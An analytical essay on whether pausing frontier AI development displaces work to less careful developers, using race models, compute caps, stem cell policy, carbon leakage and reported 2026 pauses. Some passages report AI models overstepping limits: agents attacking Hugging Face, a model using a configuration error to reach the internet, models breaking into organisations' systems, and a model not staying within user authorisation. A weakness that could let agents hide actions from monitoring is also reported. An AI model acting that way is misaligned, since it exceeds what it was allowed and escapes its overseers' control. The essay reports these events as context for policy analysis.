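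In the model, a developer may reduce the risk by leaving the race. In the table's most hostile five-team race, where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk falls from 60% to 50% if one team drops out. If one of only two teams leaves, the other has no competitor and chooses complete safety. But if everyone knows every team's capability and the leader leaves, the second team takes the lead. Its lead over the third team is, on average, as large as the old leader's was over the second, and the risk stays the same.

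All the teams in the model care equally about disaster, so it doesn't cover a careful developer dropping out and leaving the race to more reckless ones. For a rough estimate of that case, suppose one team in the five-team race, where the risk is 60%, is more careful than the rest. Suppose also that it would win one time in five and the others would keep taking a 60% risk. The race would be safer with the careful team than without it only if that team's own risk were below 10%. That is difficult to achieve, because taking more precautions slows a team down and makes it win less often.

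Defenders of the displacement argument would reply that some rivals take risks because they don't believe in the danger, so having one fewer competitor would not make them more careful. Karnofsky's description of companies waiting to exploit a pause suggests that some rivals may be like this. The case for stopping is stronger if a careful developer's rivals take risks mainly because they fear losing to it.

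## How a pause meant for everyone can fall hardest on careful developers

A pause that covers every developer can remove the fear of being overtaken only if it slows them all. In 2023 the AI-policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who favoured slower progress, warned that it would be bad to slow safer developers more than the rest. He accepted that a careful developer could still cause a catastrophe, but thought it more likely than others to slow down near the point of danger, release its systems cautiously, and take on the "alignment tax", the extra time and money needed to make a system safe. If a pause slows careful developers more than others, AI may arrive later and still be more dangerous.

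Some supporters of regulation expect it to fall hardest on less careful developers. Careful developers already test, guard and delay their models, so a law requiring everyone to do so would change little for them and a lot for their rivals. This argument answers only some of the distortions below well.

### Who answers a voluntary call

Any developer can ignore a voluntary call for a pause, and those that act on it tend to be the ones that were already worried. For example, Anthropic delayed pretraining (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). In a passage of his essay quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic chose it "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", so a developer with a lower standard would have had no reason to wait.

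Full compliance also becomes less likely as the number of developers grows. If each of five developers independently has an 80% chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is only about one in three. Those that refuse will probably be among the less careful, because a company that doubts the danger has little reason to pause or to spend much on safety.

The events of 2026 fit this only roughly. OpenAI also paused some of its work after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a developer may hold back because an incident alarmed it rather than because it was already careful. Grace also argues that restraint can spread beyond the people who are worried. If enough researchers decide that some kind of work is bad, others may avoid it to protect their reputations, and local governments may pass similar rules without a treaty. Amodei doesn't rely on this. UA.News quotes him as saying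 that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law".

### What the rule covers

A law has to define what it restricts. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, gave an example in 2022 of how such a definition could go wrong. Suppose the public becomes alarmed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and demands limits on the computing power of AGI companies. The limits might apply to companies that have AGI safety teams but not to companies that are sceptical about AGI and its dangers and say they are just building powerful tools, even if both groups are training much the same kind of system.

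Shah's rule goes wrong because it depends on how a company describes itself. A participant in a later debate endorsed stopping any product whose designers say it has a significant chance of conquering humanity. A company could escape that rule by keeping quiet, and its managers would have a reason not to let anyone investigate the danger. Companies that had been frank about the risks would have to stop.

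Lawmakers can avoid this by regulating the training run instead of the company. If they cap the computation that goes into a model, it doesn't matter whether the developer calls the result AGI or a tool. Belrose predicted that developers would get round such a cap by building models that use fewer parameters more efficiently, and there is some evidence that they could. A common estimate of the computation in a training run is

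6 × parameters × tokens.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for the original GPT-4 is about six times as high, yet DeepSeek-V3 did better on most tests. A cap at GPT-4's level of computation would have allowed DeepSeek-V3. The model was also below the threshold of 10^25 operations at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

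A cap on computation therefore favours developers who trail the leaders but use computation more efficiently, whether or not they are careful. Regulators could lower the cap as methods improve, but they would then have to supervise many more developers.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, wants governments to pause first and work out the technical details later, because she thinks AI is already too dangerous. Pausing first is risky if the details decide who has to stop. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post from August 2026, suggests drafting laws for likely emergencies in advance, so that legislators have a carefully designed bill to pass when an incident frightens them into acting. Drafting first seems better, though it helps only if the bills are ready in time.

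### Where the work goes

National laws apply only within a country's borders. Belrose expected a pause in Western countries to lead the least safety-conscious researchers to join companies based elsewhere, often without moving. She thought illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries would rent computers abroad, and that governments outside the pause would take the opportunity to attract AI investment.

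No country has paused AI research for long enough to test this. The nearest evidence comes from American controls on chip exports to China. Chinese companies partly made up for the shortage by renting machines abroad and smuggling chips, which shows that developers will evade a national rule when they badly want to. But the controls still left them with far less computing power than American companies. A researcher who moved abroad to escape a pause would face the same problem in any country where chips were scarce.

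Some developers could also avoid a pause through an exemption. In a 2026 paper that favours moving quickly towards AGI and perhaps pausing briefly near the end, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ways a pause could backfire. One was that if governments exempted national security, AI work might move from civilian companies to the military. Bostrom thinks this could bring more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent alignment work. A developer that refused military contracts on principle would not benefit from the exemption.

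The EU's AI Act has an exemption of this kind, for systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes. There is no good evidence so far that civilian developers have moved work into the military to escape the Act, but they have had little reason to, because it regulates AI without pausing it. Bostrom notes that an international ban on all new frontier systems, with effective verification, might avoid the problem. He also thinks such a ban would be more likely to become permanent, and that the body enforcing it could become oppressive.

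Some developers might cheat on a pause. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation between a supporter of a pause and antra, a contributor at Anima Labs, that left the supporter warier of pausing. antra argues that AI is unusually hard to ban because it is useful even in secret, whereas a weapon of mass destruction has few everyday uses and deters nobody unless its owner reveals it. antra expects any ban on training to break down within three or four years. Few investors now fund new ways of building AI, because they expect the biggest companies to win by using more computing power. A pause that stopped those companies would give outsiders a chance, and antra thinks the outsiders could hide the equipment they needed.

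In the comments on the post, critics replied that nobody can hide a data centre that uses several gigawatts, and antra answered that research on more efficient methods takes far less power. One critic guessed that governments could track about 100 times as much computing power as would go untracked.

We can use that guess for a rough calculation. Suppose, as Parrack's figures imply, that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. A secret project with a hundredth of the computing power would then work at a tenth of the open industry's speed. If the open industry could halve the computation needed for a given model every eight months, the secret project would take 80 months per halving. It would need between six and seven halvings, or about 44 years, to make up for having so few chips. The main threat is therefore a group that steals a model's weights, benefits from research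 that others publish, or gets chips from a government, rather than one working alone in secret.

Governments have cheated on such agreements before. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them and then ran a huge secret programme for nearly two decades. The treaty had no inspectors, so it restrained only the countries that meant to keep it. One of Bostrom's readers objected that cheating and displacement show only that a pause might fail, and that a successful one would prevent both. This is true, but governments can choose only among pauses they can enforce.

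### Who catches up during a freeze

A freeze can bind developers unequally even if everyone obeys it. The 2023 open letter asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Carl Shulman, who helped devise the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, points out that the request, though nominally global, applied at the time only to the leading American company. Everyone else was still below the limit and could keep building more powerful systems until they reached it.

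The next table shows how many months each of four imaginary developers trails the leader. A ceiling stops the leader at its current level, and the others continue at the leader's old speed until they reach the ceiling.

| Developer | At the start | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 12 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

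After six months, the leader has lost its lead and three developers are level. Stein-Perlman considers this a harm in itself, because he thinks AI is more dangerous when more developers are near the frontier and the gaps between them are small. The race model supports his view, at least when all the teams know one another's capabilities, because a leader that has lost its lead can't take any safety precautions without falling behind.

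In practice followers would probably catch up more slowly than this, since a paused leader gives them less to copy. Shulman accepts that an American slowdown would hold China back somewhat for this reason, but he still expects the gap to narrow, leaving both countries less room for caution when it matters most. One person who disagreed with him suggested that if China credibly paused, the United States might feel less hurried and pause too, or use its larger lead to be more careful. Shulman thinks China could respond to an American pause in either of these ways but is unlikely to.

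The timing that suits alignment researchers makes the problem worse. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander describes a "surgical" pause that would come just before AI becomes dangerous. At that point, the ceiling may stop only the leader, because no other developer is close enough to reach it. Amodei's proposed legal wait after training could have a similar effect if it applied only to models that advance the frontier. The leader would have to wait 90 days after training each new model, while a follower could build an equally good one a few months later without waiting.

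However, the followers in the table can't overtake the leader, because they have to stop at the same ceiling. The leader loses its lead but doesn't fall behind, whereas it would if it stopped alone. The freeze also penalises whichever developer is in front, which is not always the most careful one. If B is more careful than A, the freeze helps B. Nobody has imposed such a ceiling on frontier AI, so this argument rests on simple arithmetic, but its conclusion is hard to avoid if followers really are free to continue.

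### What developers do while they wait

A pause on large training runs leaves developers free to prepare for the next run. Anthropic has done some of this during its own delay. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

A pause meant to make time for safety research favours developers that spend more of it preparing for their next large training runs. Suppose two developers are level when a one-year ban on such runs begins. One keeps all its researchers working on better training methods, while the other moves half of its researchers to safety. If progress is proportional to staff, the second developer will be six months behind when the ban ends. If progress rises only with the square root of staff, it will be about three and a half months behind.

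A pause also favors developers with large savings. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years during a pause, so after three years the same budget would buy about 2.3 times as much. Those developers could train much bigger models as soon as the pause ended, and AI might advance in a sudden jump that gave safety researchers little time to react.

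How much a pause hurts careful developers depends largely on how it ends. If it ends on a fixed date, the developer with the best training methods and the most chips restarts in the strongest position. If each developer must first show that it meets a safety standard, one that moved its staff to safety research during the pause may restart first. That would reward safety work, provided the standard is hard to meet with paperwork alone.

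Developers would also disagree about how long the pause should last. In the table above, A wants it to end at once, B would be content with three months, and D would like a year. Each could sincerely believe its preferred date was also the safest. antra also expects businesses threatened by AI to support restrictions to protect themselves, and lobbyists for AI companies to push for whatever makes the most money. Belrose adds that pressure to end the pause would grow as countries outside it made progress.

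Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, finds that moratoriums on technology tend either to end quickly or to become indefinite bans. He would much prefer a brief AI pause to an indefinite one. His examples of moratoriums that ended quickly include the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Neither involved companies racing for a market as large as AI's, so they are poor guides to whether rivals would manipulate the end date, a worry that remains plausible but untested.

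### What careful developers lose besides time

Careful developers lose money and staff to rivals only when a pause is uneven. If it stopped everyone equally, customers would have no better model to switch to, and researchers who wanted to work on the frontier would have nowhere to go. OpenAI's complaint that its September pause hurt its ability to compete is some evidence of such losses. It is weaker evidence than sales figures would be, because OpenAI was also asking for rules that would bind its competitors.

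If staff leave the careful company, the companies outside the pause could also become less careful. If Belrose is right about who would leave, those companies would gain the researchers who worry least about safety. The careful company would keep its more cautious researchers, but they would have less influence on frontier systems.

A careful developer may also lose its say in what counts as safe. Regulators will ask people who work with the newest models what those models can do, and after an uneven pause those people may work for less careful companies. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, worried in 2023 that campaigning for a pause would have a similar effect on the whole safety community. He wanted the best machine-learning researchers to discuss their work there, so that governments could draw on the community's expertise when the public demanded regulation. He feared that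 it would instead become like the environmental movement, which has a wide reach but has driven away many competent people in the relevant fields. One critic replied that a similar movement for AI safety might win national laws and hundreds of billions of dollars for research. Ngo granted that climate activists had done well at getting money into renewable energy, but he thought alignment research was much harder to speed up. He also said that he cared about the culture and psychology of the people in a movement as well as what it achieved. Both the outcome he feared and the one the critic described were speculative.

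Bostrom also says that people who call for a pause may lose credibility if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows. A careful developer that had publicly supported the pause would then find it harder to get people to listen when the danger was greater.

### Why an enforced rule may cost careful developers least

Most of these distortions arise because some developers can avoid the rule. If none can, a careful developer may gain an advantage, because it already does much of what the rule requires.

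Suppose a careful developer spends two and a half months on safety precautions for each new model, and a careless one spends half a month. A new law requires both to spend three months. If both comply, the careful developer loses half a month per model and the careless one loses two and a half. The careless developer may comply only in part, so the last column of the table shows how much of its extra delay the law must impose for the careful developer to be no worse off relative to the careless one.

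| Rule | Extra delay for the careful developer | Extra delay for the careless one, if it complies | Compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months of precautions | 0.5 months | 2.5 months | 20% |
| Six months of precautions | 3.5 months | 5.5 months | 64% |
| Six-month halt for everyone | 6 months | 6 months | 100% |

A modest standard can favour careful developers even if enforcement is poor. A stricter one needs better enforcement to do so, because it requires more than careful developers already do. A flat halt applies to them regardless of their existing precautions, so any cheating puts them at a disadvantage. The claim that regulation burdens careful developers least is therefore much more convincing for safety standards than for a pause in the ordinary sense.

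The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much more a law would cost one frontier developer than another. Companies that ask for regulation may also prefer rules they already meet, even if other rules would do more for safety. A fixed cost, such as a $10 million audit, would hardly matter to Anthropic but could ruin a small developer that was just as careful.

If rivals abroad don't comply, which is possible, any extra delay falls entirely on developers at home. The United States leads China by about seven months. A delay of half a month per model would reduce that lead only slightly, but a six-month halt could use up most of it.

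## What happened when developers and countries held back

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their most advanced work more than once in 2026. Neither did so to test whether restraint slows the whole field, and each chose what to disclose about its pauses. Economists have better measurements of restraint in embryonic stem cell research and climate policy, though neither is very much like AI.

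### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A few weeks later, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra was significantly better at cybersecurity tasks and might be able to find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra while it tightened its safeguards, The Straits Times reported on 8 August in *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

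Ten days later OpenAI announced that it had gone further. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that let them execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each task before allowing it to resume.

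OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, partly to collect evidence that the large run would be safe. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

Some safety research seems to have stopped too. Help Net Security reported that many tasks had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, and that the company was moving safety and alignment work first, which it would not have needed to do if the pause had spared that work. Because safety work moved first, capability research lost more time than safety research did, as a useful slowdown requires.

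The hold on the large run was short. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, says the run went ahead on 28 August, and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* had described Astra as the model the run would produce. Six days is too short for that, so the version customers received probably depended little on the run, and outsiders can't tell how much the hold delayed Astra's release.

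OpenAI said that the new security requirements had caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. The only number it published was an estimate that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the model activity being monitored. The Straits Times shortened this to 20% more computing power, which sounds like a much larger increase. If the monitored activity took up a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, for example, monitoring would add 5% to the total. Monitoring is also an ongoing part of running models more safely, so OpenAI would need the extra computing power even if it never paused again.

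### OpenAI's September pause

The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause lasted at most 11 days.

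During those days OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that nobody at the company had known about, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. Weaker models could not have done this safety work as well, and OpenAI did it while training was stopped. This supports the view that researchers have plenty to do with existing models during a short pause.

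OpenAI resumed training three weeks before it announced this on 23 October, so a rival considering in mid-October whether to join the pause might not have known that it had already ended. Outsiders could not easily check OpenAI's repairs either. Earlier in the year, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this.

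OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure for lost sales, customers, staff or months of progress. The claim is plausible, since even an 11-day stop leaves expensive researchers and chips underused. But without a figure, nobody can compare what OpenAI lost with what the pause achieved.

At the end of September, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users authorised. OpenAI had already paid for the training, so it gave up whatever revenue the model would have earned, an amount it has not disclosed. The decision also left rivals with one fewer product to compete with or learn from.

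### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's first and longest delay of the year was with Mythos, which it kept from general release between February and June because it thought the model too dangerous for the public. In October Amodei wrote on X that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, Tech Trenches reports. His estimate is vague, but it is more specific than anything OpenAI has said about its own losses. He presumably meant the lead that customers could see, because Anthropic could keep working with Mythos in private. An unauthorised group did get access to the model in April, on the day Anthropic announced it.

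In late July, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had broken into the computer systems of three organisations during testing. A month later, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The halted evaluations were safety research, meant to measure how dangerous the models were. Anthropic published no estimate of the effect of either halt, and on 22 September it released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

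Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Like the hold on Mythos, the delay did not follow an incident. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. In the meantime, according to Mathur, the company has been building highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and replacing outside software with its own. It has also begun to check, before adopting a major new training method, whether the method would make models harder to monitor. That check could slow capability research for longer than the delay, though Anthropic has not said whether it has rejected any methods.

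Nobody outside the company saw the original timetable, and Tech Trenches objects that nobody will see when pretraining starts. However, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its stock market listing. A false statement there could have serious legal consequences, and even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. Jacob Young, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, adds that employees would probably expose the pause if Amodei had faked it after announcing it so publicly. These are fair reasons to believe that the delay is real, but they are weak evidence of how long it is. Anthropic might have started late anyway, as large engineering projects often do.

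Anthropic's share price doesn't show how much the delay cost the company. The shares rose by 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. But investors had already known about the delay for five weeks, so they learned little new about it from the essay. The index company MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. The flotation is slightly better evidence. Investors put $81 billion into Anthropic after reading in its prospectus that safety measures might slow it down, so a delay of a few weeks evidently did not deter them, though a delay of two years might.

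Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead "at many points". If so, he could help this debate a good deal by publishing estimates of what it gave up. Both companies must have forecast how each delay would affect their sales, and those forecasts would be far more informative than the general descriptions they have given in public.

### What rivals did in the meantime

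Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when it launched the last, Gemini 4 Neon. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker blog post hostile to Anthropic, reports Google's claim that Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The claim covers only programming, though that is commercially important work.

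Neon did not take the place of the model that Anthropic postponed. Pretraining for that model would have begun in November. Pretraining takes months, and reinforcement learning and safety tests follow it, so the model would not have been on sale by 18 November even if Anthropic had kept to its timetable. Neon was competing with models that Anthropic had finished earlier, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November. If the delay gives Google an advantage, it will show up in 2027.

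Google must also have trained at least the first Gemini 4 models before October, so it could not have planned them in response to Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more likely to have helped Google, because it removed a competing product in the month the Gemini 4 launches began. Even then, Google would have gained customers but not necessarily made faster technical progress.

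Sales figures would show whether customers switched companies, but only if they covered several months before and after a pause. Developers often try a new model on the day it comes out, so a jump in Google's share of spending on one day, or on one marketplace, would reflect the launch more than its competitors' restraint. Even figures for a longer period would have to be compared with those from earlier launches by companies whose rivals had not paused.

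There is no sign that Google slowed down because the others had. Four frontier models in about five weeks is a fast schedule, and in September Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps build better AI. Anthropic did not visibly wait for OpenAI either, launching Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause, though it had no doubt prepared the launch long before.

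Anthropic's later delay could be read as a response to OpenAI's. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much in the autumn. He suspects Anthropic was also less worried about Chinese competitors, because the American companies had made distillation harder. If he is right, OpenAI's trouble let Anthropic be careful without losing much of its relative position. Amodei does not give this as a reason for the delay, and the idea is a guess about his motives.

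A company can only match restraint that it can see. OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and its rivals must have had the same difficulty judging OpenAI's pause. The lack of any visible response is therefore weak evidence about what rivals would do if they could verify that a leading developer had stopped for six months, though it is fairly good evidence that announcing a pause of a few weeks does not by itself persuade them to join.

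The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models seem to have had more influence than the pauses. The Straits Times reports that the break-ins prompted more than 1,000 technology workers to sign a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown.

### Why nobody can see the pauses in the overall pace

Even if all of these pauses worked perfectly, their effect on the whole field would be too small to detect. Suppose again that a developer supplies 20% of frontier progress and stops completely. Each day of its pause delays the field by a fifth of a day, or less if rivals take over some of the work.

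| Pause | Length | Delay to the field if nobody takes over the work | Delay if rivals take over 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 14 days | 2.8 days | 0.6 days |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days at most | 2.2 days | 0.4 days |
| Anthropic, November to January | 42 days at least | 8.4 days | 1.7 days |

These figures are somewhat too high, since each company stopped only part of its work. They are also tiny compared with the usual irregularity of AI progress. Developers release major models weeks or months apart, and a software fault can delay a launch by a week. A researcher looking at test scores for the whole field could not detect an eight-day delay, let alone a two-day one.

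The underlying pace of AI progress was changing at the same time. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Measuring the effect of a pause requires knowing how fast the field would have moved without it, and nobody knows the 2026 pace precisely enough. Progress might speed up after a pause and still be slower than it would have been without one.

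The effect of OpenAI's pauses is also hard to measure because they came at moments of unusually rapid progress, when its models had just become much better at hacking and had escaped their restrictions. Comparing the months before and after would mix up the effect of a pause with the effect of whatever had made it necessary. Because these pauses followed incidents, they are little evidence of whether a developer would stop before anything had gone wrong. The only examples of that are Anthropic's hold on Mythos and its delay to pretraining.

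The events of 2026 show that a leading developer can stop training its best models for days or weeks, do useful security work in the meantime, and start again without an obvious collapse in its business. Before then, people could reasonably doubt that any frontier company would do this voluntarily. We don't know whether one could keep it up for a year, and for evidence about longer periods of restraint we have to look at other fields.

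### American limits on stem cell research

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on human embryonic stem cells only if the research used existing cell lines. A cell line is a population of cells that laboratories keep growing and share with one another. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. President Barack Obama reversed the policy in 2009.

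*Growing Stem Cells* (2012), by the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, measured what happened to follow-on research by counting later papers that cited important earlier ones, since scientists usually cite the discoveries they build on. It then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. This removes trends that affect both groups, such as general growth in biology, but it assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the policy.

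One study found that American research on human embryonic stem cells fell 35–40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it shrank afterwards. Scientists at elite American universities, and Americans who worked with foreign partners, drove the recovery. Some states also helped. In 2004, for instance, Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem cell research.

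One country's restriction therefore slowed that country's work substantially, at least for a while, even though determined people could get round it. Researchers took years to find other ways, which counts against the view that restraint is useless because somebody will always find one.

The study is weaker evidence about research worldwide. It measures how far American research fell below an expected level that was based partly on research elsewhere. If foreign laboratories took over some of the work, the American shortfall would look larger than it was. Suppose they produced 10% more than they would have without Bush's policy, and American output fell 35% short of the foreign trend. The true American loss would be 28.5%, because 0.65 × 1.1 is 0.715, and foreign laboratories would have made up part of that loss.

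Restrictions can change the direction of research as well as its speed. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka and his colleague Kazutoshi Takahashi turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic ones, and researchers did the same with human cells the following year. This gave scientists a way to avoid using embryos. It is unclear whether the American limits encouraged this less controversial method, because Yamanaka worked in Kyoto and might well have done the same thing without them.

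The most important difference from AI is the source of funding. Bush's policy hurt scientists who depended on federal grants, and it did the least lasting damage to those with other funds and contacts abroad. Frontier AI developers have plenty of both. If Congress refused to fund capability research, OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly be affected. A ban on certain training runs would affect them much more than Bush's policy affected Harvard, because they could not avoid it by using private money.

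AI developers that slow down can also lose customers to a foreign laboratory within days, which doesn't happen to university biologists. AI companies keep their best methods secret, while biologists publish most of their results, so an AI developer that stopped would leave less for others to build on. And a country that falls behind in AI may fear that a rival will use its lead to dominate it, which is not usually a concern in stem cell research. These differences would tend to make displacement faster in AI than it was in biology.

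### Carbon leakage

Climate economists have studied displacement more than anyone else. If one country taxes carbon dioxide, a steel company may move production to a country that doesn't, or lose sales to a competitor there. The tax also reduces demand for coal and oil, which lowers their price and encourages other countries to burn more. Economists call the resulting rise in emissions elsewhere carbon leakage. If a group of countries cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and the rest of the world emits 14 tonnes more because of it, the leakage rate is 14%.

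The leakage rate corresponds to *r*, the fraction of a paused developer's work that moves to its rivals. Restraint achieves nothing at a leakage rate of 100% and does harm above that.

Most estimates of leakage come from computer models of the world economy. A 2014 meta-analysis of 25 such studies by Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion found that typical estimates ran from 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%, when countries took no special steps to prevent leakage. The models mostly assume that many companies compete in each industry and that buyers don't regard foreign steel as a perfect substitute for domestic steel. The results depend heavily on these assumptions. In a 2005 model by Mustafa Babiker, a few large companies dominate energy-intensive industries and become more efficient as they grow. Leakage reached 130% in one version, so climate policy in rich countries raised the world's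 emissions in the model.

Studies of what countries and companies actually did also disagree. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, 2012) compared countries that had accepted limits under the Kyoto Protocol with countries that had not. Those with limits cut emissions within their borders by about 7%, but their carbon footprints, which include emissions from making the goods they import, did not fall. Taken at face value, these results mean that leakage cancelled the whole cut. However, China joined the World Trade Organization at about the time many countries ratified the protocol, and its exports would have grown quickly even without the protocol. The study tried to separate the effects of the two events, which is hard to do.

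Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies*, used more detailed data, tracking the emissions of 1,122 multinational companies by region from 2007 to 2014. Some had factories in Europe that needed permits to emit carbon dioxide, and could have shifted production to their own factories elsewhere. The study found no evidence that they had. Permits were cheap for much of that period, and governments gave many away to the industries most likely to move, so a stricter policy might have had a different result.

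The next table applies the report's formula to these rates for a developer that supplies 20% of frontier progress and stops. The rate for Aichele and Felbermayr is a rough estimate inferred from their result.

| Leakage rate | Where it comes from | What would happen to the field |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | Slows by 20% |
| 14% | Average in Branger and Quirion | Slows by 17.2% |
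| 100% | Aichele and Felbermayr | No change |
| 130% | Babiker's extreme case | Speeds up by 6% |

The lower rates are encouraging because advocates of climate policy were also warned that it would only send the work elsewhere, and so far it mostly has not. But there are good reasons to expect more displacement in AI. Steelworks last for decades and steel is expensive to ship, while a business can often switch AI models in an afternoon. A few companies dominate frontier AI, and each gets better at building models as it earns more and runs more experiments. These conditions are closer to those in Babiker's model than to those in the models that produced the 14% average.

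A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so the damage depends on the sum of all countries' emissions. In AI, the most capable system matters more than the total. If the leader pauses, a developer a month behind can replace it almost completely, even if no staff or customers move. But followers copy the leader's advances, so they may slow down when it does, whereas few factories in countries without a carbon tax depend on factories in countries that have one.

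A careful country can also help others by making cleaner technology cheaper. Germany's solar subsidies expanded the market for panels and helped lower their price everywhere. Most leakage estimates leave out this effect. A developer that slowed down might help in a similar way by publishing safety methods cheap enough for its rivals to use.

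## Rules that tie one developer's restraint to its rivals'

A developer that stops alone may fall behind a less careful rival. It can reduce that risk by making its restraint depend on what its rivals do, or by supporting rules that bind them too. Anthropic and OpenAI proposed several such arrangements in 2026. The table starts with the weakest.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Who would check | If a developer ignored it | Safety work |
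|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promises about competitors (February) | Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic | Bad publicity | Not specified |
| Anthropic's conditional pledge (June) | Anthropic | Nobody yet | Bad publicity | Not specified |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence (November) | Developers that agree to them | Not specified | Not specified | Needed to pass each threshold |
| Amodei's proposed law (November) | Every frontier company under the law | Government agencies, licensed testers, evaluators inside companies | An agency could block training, internal use or release | Exempt from the waiting period |

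### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause because it feared that less careful developers would take over. It added three conditional promises in an appendix to the new policy. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

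Anthropic may already be close to that level. METR estimates that the company's pace has roughly doubled, though it measured this against a more recent pace than the 2018–2024 average. Anthropic decides for itself whether a model qualifies.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one, it promises to delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead", a term it doesn't define. If it were five months ahead and considered a lead of less than three months insignificant, it would have to wait two months at most. The promise will rarely apply, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and keep their best models private.

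Anthropic makes a different promise for the case where competitors are close but careful. It will match their precautions, and delay its own work until it has, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that its risks are contained. Anthropic would need to see rivals' safety evidence in detail to know that this promise applied, and companies usually keep much of that evidence secret. OpenAI's complaint that it can't tell whether other developers follow comparable standards suggests how hard it would be to know.

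Neither promise applies if even one close rival is careless, or merely secretive. That follows from Anthropic's reasons for abandoning the old promise, but it leaves the company free to continue in the situation that people who fear a race worry about most.

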